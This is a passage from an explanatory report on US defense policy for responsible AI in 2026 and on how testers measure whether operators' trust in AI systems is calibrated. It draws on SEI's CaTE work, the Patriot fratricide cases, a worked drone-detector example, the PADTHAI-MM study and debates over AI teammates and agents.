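The Toolkit is voluntary and has no legal or policy authority of its own, so a program manager can ignore its gates. Projects may also need to set their own thresholds for the gates. The updated Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, set a stronger rule by requiring projects to show that they had plans to stay consistent with the five principles and the 2022 strategy. Using the Toolkit was one way to do so.

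### Which of these policies still apply

As of December 2026, the five principles still appear to be in force, but the department's leaders have changed much of the policy around them. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarizes for contractors. The administration now calls the Defense Department the "Department of War."

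The AI strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026) neither mentions nor rescinds the five principles. In a section on "clarifying" responsible AI, Hegseth rejects "utopian idealism" and bars models with ideological tuning that interferes with truthful answers. He also orders the AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memorandum. That order covers the 2022 strategy and probably the Toolkit, so a team should check for revised versions before relying on either.

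Defense One (2026) counted responsible AI among the "blockers" that the strategy would eliminate. The memorandum's own list of blockers includes data sharing, contracting, and test and evaluation, but doesn't name responsible AI. Still, Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and he created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The principles are department policy, so the board could presumably waive requirements based on them.

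Two of the new rules affect the worksheets directly. In one, Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until July 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. The reliable principle calls for explicit, well-defined uses, which such a clause doesn't provide. The program office would have to define them separately, and the planning worksheet is a sensible place to do it.

He also wants vendors' latest models in service within 30 days of their public release. Six to 18 hours of worksheets would fit easily into that time, but repeating the tests that support the answers would be much harder to do for every new model.

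In June 2026 President Trump replaced President Biden's memorandum on AI in national security with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and keeps commanders accountable for lawful use. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action, which is close to the governable principle and to DIU's deployment stage.

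The equitable principle has less support in the new documents. Both prohibit ideological bias, but neither specifically addresses uneven performance, such as a detector that works badly at dusk or on one group of people.

Trump also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, a deadline that passed by the end of September. The wording of that update determines whether weapons projects must still show consistency with the five principles, so a weapons team should check it first.

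For other projects, these changes affect the DIU guidelines less because the guidelines were never department policy. Dunnmon presented them as guidance from DIU's experience, and they bind a vendor only if the contract includes them. A program manager who wants the worksheets can still write them into the statement of work, along with funding for someone to monitor the system after launch.

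## Testing whether people trust a system the right amount

Monitoring a system after launch, which DIU's customers rarely paid for, can reveal how often it fails. To learn whether operators know when to expect a failure, someone has to watch them use the system. SEI has worked on this problem by advising organizations that are considering an AI system and through a research center for measuring trust.

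### What to find out before adopting a system

In October 2023, Smith and two SEI design researchers, Katherine-Marie Robinson and Alex Steiner, discussed how to measure trustworthiness. According to SEI Podcasts (2023), building the right level of trust depends on managing people's expectations of what AI can do.

An organization should start with the users, because it can't manage expectations it doesn't know about. In her 2024 talk, Smith asks who will use the system, when and in what context, how well people accept the systems they have now, and what problems already exist. Suppose an air base wants software that spots intruders on camera. If the guards ignore their present alarm because foxes keep setting it off, they may ignore the new one too, however accurate it is, and the buyer wouldn't learn this from the vendor's test results.

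Smith calls measures such as accuracy, speed and robustness necessary but "not adequate", partly because a model can be right for the wrong reasons. Her slides, drawing on research led by her colleague Anusha Sinha, show images that a classifier correctly labels "balance beam". The classifier then gives a horizontal bar the same label, so it had probably learned to recognize something about gymnasiums, yet its earlier correct answers had still raised its score. In Smith's higher-stakes example, a system predicts that "Carol" organized a protest when she was only in town at the time. An explanation of what the model relied on could expose this kind of error before anyone acts on it.

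Smith also lists ways the world can differ from the training data. A sensor may degrade, somebody may change the data pipeline, or an unfamiliar kind of object may appear. A buyer could test for each of these. For the air base, the tests might include a dirty lens, a software update and an intruder on an electric scooter. She wants to know why the model is uncertain in such cases, how it should respond, and how it should communicate the likelihood of failure to the operator.

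Usage is the hardest of Smith's measures to interpret. Guards may consult a tool constantly because it deserves their trust, because they trust it too much, or because their commander ordered them to. To interpret usage figures, evaluators also need a record of when the tool was right.

### Why one score misleads

A hypothetical detector that marks vehicles in drone footage is right 90% of the time by day and 60% by night. Its operator accepts 80% of its outputs in both conditions and is as likely to accept a wrong one as a right one. An evaluator who saw only the detector's average accuracy of 75% and the operator's acceptance rate of 80% would probably conclude that the operator's trust was about right.

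| | Day | Night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Correct outputs | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Outputs the operator accepts | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Errors the operator accepts | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Correct outputs the operator rejects | 18 | 12 | 30 |

The operator trusts the detector too little during the day and far too much at night, and the two mistakes nearly cancel out in the average. The human check also achieves very little, because a quarter of the accepted outputs are wrong, the same as the detector's own error rate.

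Separate figures for day and night would expose the problem, but an operator could match the detector's accuracy in both conditions, accepting 90% of outputs by day and 60% by night, without being able to tell good outputs from bad. In that case, 33 errors would get through instead of 40. Most of the improvement has to come from recognizing particular errors, so a tester should record whether each output was right and what the operator did with it. The tester also has to consider the consequences of each kind of mistake, because accepting a false target could kill someone, while rejecting a real one might only mean a second look.

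Success in one task can encourage too much trust in another, as happened with the US Army's Patriot missile system. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), a review for defense testers, reports that the Patriot intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The operators had time to examine the tracks and stop both engagements, but the Army had trained them to trust the system even when it reported something unusual.

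Before the war, testers had run a few intercept tests against aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft, and hundreds of simulated flights. Friendly aircraft then flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features that the tests hadn't included. Patriot's perfect record against missiles was a poor predictor of how it would treat friendly jets. Razin and Alexander acknowledge that overtrust wasn't the only cause of the deaths, but crews whose trust was better calibrated might have prevented them.

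### CaTE and its guidebook

When CaTE, SEI's center for measuring trust, opened in 2023, no established standards existed for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI systems, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*. CaTE's job was to develop them with all the military branches and partners in industry and academia.

The Pentagon's project on calibrated trust in AI began as a pilot with about $20 million, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on ‘calibrated trust’ in AI*. Kim Sablon, the Pentagon's principal director for trusted AI and autonomy, wanted to bring researchers and testers together. She planned to collect qualitative data from tabletop exercises, in which people talk through a mission, and use it to design simulations. She also wanted degree or certification programs for people who test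 responsible AI.

CaTE's main public product is a guidebook by Andrew Mellinger, Tyler Brooks, Christopher Fairfax and Daniel Justice of SEI, dated April 11, 2025. It covers how to develop and test lethal autonomous weapons that contain machine-learning models. A secondary research note, *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), describes the guidebook's emphasis as "system trustworthiness and operator trust". Testers need to assess both, because tests of the weapon alone could miss how its crew misuses it, and a crew surveyed about a bad weapon might rate it highly because they like it.

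The focus on weapons probably makes the guidebook less useful to a hospital or a bank. Sablon hoped in 2023 that the 2025 budget would sustain CaTE's work, but neither her remarks nor the later note on the guidebook shows whether the center was still running in late 2026.

Other Pentagon guidance also treats the operator as part of the test. Slides from CSIAC (2025) on the department's AI test guidebook list three components of a model's trustworthiness: it dependably does its job when used correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things when used correctly, and its intended users will dependably use it correctly. By that standard, the night operator's 32 accepted errors count against the detector as well as the operator.

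Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, urge the department to treat testing as a process rather than a single event, and to begin it at the start of the system's life cycle. That would give developers time to fix such a problem.

### Measuring soldiers' trust in armed systems

As part of CaTE, the Army's Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory set out to develop standards for measuring trust in AI-enabled armaments. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues describe collecting data from soldiers in tabletop exercises, mock battles, simulations and engineering events. The abstract reports over 80 soldiers, and the full paper reports 114.

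The researchers wrote a survey about trust in AI weapons. They also joined soldiers on live exercises with real systems and recorded problems in how people and equipment worked together. They used what they learned to set up a virtual experiment with the same terrain, controllers and systems.

In a virtual copy, researchers could make the detector fail at a chosen moment and see which soldiers notice. A survey alone can't show this. A live exercise is realistic but hard to repeat, and commanders are unlikely to let a researcher make an armed system fail on purpose.

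The abstract's main results are the survey and the data collection methods. It gives no figures on how closely the soldiers' trust matched the weapons' performance. A survey can show that a soldier rates a weapon highly, but researchers must compare that rating with what the weapon did to judge whether the trust is calibrated. The number of soldiers and the use of real equipment still make the study a better starting point than asking civilians to imagine a battle.

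### A design method that raised trust

PADTHAI-MM is a nine-step method for designing AI tools for intelligence analysts, and its developers have tested the resulting designs on users. It builds on the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST), which rates a tool on nine criteria taken from the intelligence community's standards for good analysis. The criteria include source quality, treatment of uncertainty and consideration of alternatives. A team sets target ratings, sketches features to meet them, tests mock-ups on people outside the team, and then builds and tests a working prototype.

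In *PADTHAI-MM*, Cohen, Kim and colleagues (2024) used the method to build READIT, a tool that summarizes large collections of text. They made one version with explanations and background information, meant to score high on MAST, and a "black box" version with only the basic functions.

The team first showed mock-ups to 43 people recruited online, 17 of whom saw the fuller version. Participants watched a walk-through but couldn't use the tool. Those who saw the fuller version rated it significantly higher on eight of the nine criteria and reported more trust. Yet pilot participants and project stakeholders strongly suggested that this design couldn't become a credible prototype for real analysts. The team redesigned it and never built the version that people had given high trust ratings.

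In the later, more realistic test, 23 analysts from the Department of Homeland Security used working prototypes to search fictitious news reports for signs of a terrorist attack. The group with the fuller version again gave higher ratings on eight criteria. They had significantly more trust in the tool's "purpose", meaning why it exists and whether that fits the user's goals. They also took 10 minutes longer to finish on average.

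Those extra minutes could have gone into useful checking or into reading more screens, and the trust ratings can't show which. The tab most strongly associated with trust in the tool's purpose was "About", which describes the platform and its technology. That page might help an analyst decide whether to use READIT at all, but it seems unlikely to help them spot a wrong summary.

Cohen and colleagues take the results as support for their method, while acknowledging that higher trust scores don't necessarily mean better performance. The results support the narrower claim that designers can use MAST to produce features that users notice and value. But the researchers designed the fuller version to satisfy the same criteria that participants then used to rate it, so higher ratings were likely. To test calibration, the team could have planted errors in some summaries and counted how many each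 group caught.

### Whether transparency improves reliance

Under Smith's framework, designers should be honest about a system's limits, but more transparency may not lead to better use. Razin and Alexander call the related belief that more transparency automatically brings more trust a widespread myth. If a system performs badly, transparency should lower people's trust in it, which would be a success.

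They also cite research showing that explanations can add to an operator's workload and cause confusion, so that people trust a good system too little. An explanation that oversimplifies the model's reasoning can lead people to trust the system too much or too little. Many users form a general impression of the system instead of examining each explanation, and the mere presence of an explanation may be enough to reassure them.

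Cohen and colleagues reach a similar view in their literature review. In many studies, explanations made a system seem more trustworthy without substantially improving people's decisions. On this evidence, designers shouldn't expect an explanation to improve reliance just because users like it.

The kind of information operators receive probably matters a great deal. Razin and Alexander argue that operators need to understand what a system can do and when to expect it to work, more than how it works inside. For the drone detector, a warning that four in ten night detections are wrong may be more useful than a colored map of the pixels that influenced each detection. A team could test this by giving the warning to some operators and the map to others, then counting the wrong detections each group accepts at night.

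### The dispute over the word "teammate"

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who helped found the study of human-computer interaction, thinks describing AI systems as teammates misleads designers. In his essay *Human-Centered AI*, which has the same title as SEI's white paper, he predicts that successful technologies will be "supertools and active appliances" rather than teammates, partners or collaborators.

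His main concern is responsibility. People who depend on automation must be able to anticipate what it will do because they, not the machines, are responsible for the outcome. He thinks this applies strongly to the military, with its chain of command.

Shneiderman also objects to the humanlike features that designers add when they imagine a machine as a colleague. Many developers believe that autonomous machines will seem less threatening if they behave like friends. His counterexample is educational software, where tutoring systems with chatty avatars gave way to online courses that let students see their own progress and choose what to do next. He would rather have designers work on visible controls and on activity logs like an aircraft's flight recorder. Anyone testing trust could also use such logs to see what the system did before the operator stepped in.

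Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) take the opposite position in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a survey with co-authors from the Army Research Laboratory. They write that as AI advances, machines must act as "effective teammates rather than mere tools". They say a good team shares an understanding of the task and of each member's role, which improves coordination and reduces miscommunication.

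This is a reasonable argument for the term. Unlike a hammer, a semi-autonomous car sometimes has to hand the job back to its user, and a designer who thinks about teams is more likely to plan the handover. The evidence that teaming works in the field is weaker. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier review of 76 studies of human-autonomy teaming, which found that most took place in laboratories and had limited relevance to real-world use.

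Smith and Shneiderman disagree less about design than their vocabulary suggests. Like Shneiderman, Smith insists that humans keep ultimate control and responsibility, and one of her slides quotes the software engineer Grady Booch on making sure that people can unplug the machines. She treats teaming mostly as a way to decide who does what.

Shneiderman's worry is more persuasive when applied to users. According to Razin and Alexander, humanlike designs lead people to expect humanlike behavior and can make them more forgiving of mistakes. An operator who forgave the detector's mistakes on bad nights, as they would a tired colleague's, would be trusting it too much. A sensible compromise is to use the language of teaming when planning roles and handovers, but not in the product's interface or advertising.

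### What AI agents add

The drone operator judges one output at a time, but an AI agent can carry out a series of actions toward a goal without anyone approving each step. A tester may then have no accepted or rejected outputs to count. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy* nonetheless calls for an urgent move from "deliberate experimentation" to use across the whole enterprise.

Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that Air Force leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with agents. Comfort alone could worsen overtrust. Permissions are more promising because commanders can tie them to test results. Using the drone detector's figures, a commander might let an agent act on detections by day but require a person to confirm them at night.

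A system's output is harder to confirm when there is little time. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) covered a September panel on defense against drones, where an attack may leave only seconds to respond. Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the weapons company Epirus, described people beginning "in the loop" and eventually moving outside it, so that they start the process and the system does the rest. In the detector example, removing the operator would let through all 50 errors instead of 40, but would also keep the 30 correct outputs that the operator rejected. Whoever starts the system would have to judge beforehand whether that trade was acceptable.

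The panelists also warned about fast and reckless enemy agents that operate with less oversight. This is a serious reason to automate some defenses, since a human who takes a minute to decide may be too late. But the need for speed doesn't improve the detector's accuracy at night, and a company that sells such defenses benefits when customers trust them.

Practice could help if it includes failures. Stassis (2026) reports in *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* that former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall considers simulations and exercises key to "boosting trust" between operators and collaborative combat aircraft, the drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. A pilot who practices only with a drone that works perfectly may come to trust it too much, as the Patriot crews did with their system. Exercises should sometimes lower trust, for example by showing the pilot what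 the drone does when it loses its data link.

Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's battle-management programs, favors limiting what AI does, at least initially. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, that in narrow uses operators still have "a fairly good intuition" about what the results should look like, so they can check the system's work. This is probably the safest way to begin, but checking gets harder as the tasks grow. An operator can see from a photograph that the detector has mistaken a barn for a truck, but may need to redo much of the planning to find a mistake in an agent's plan for a whole night of flights.
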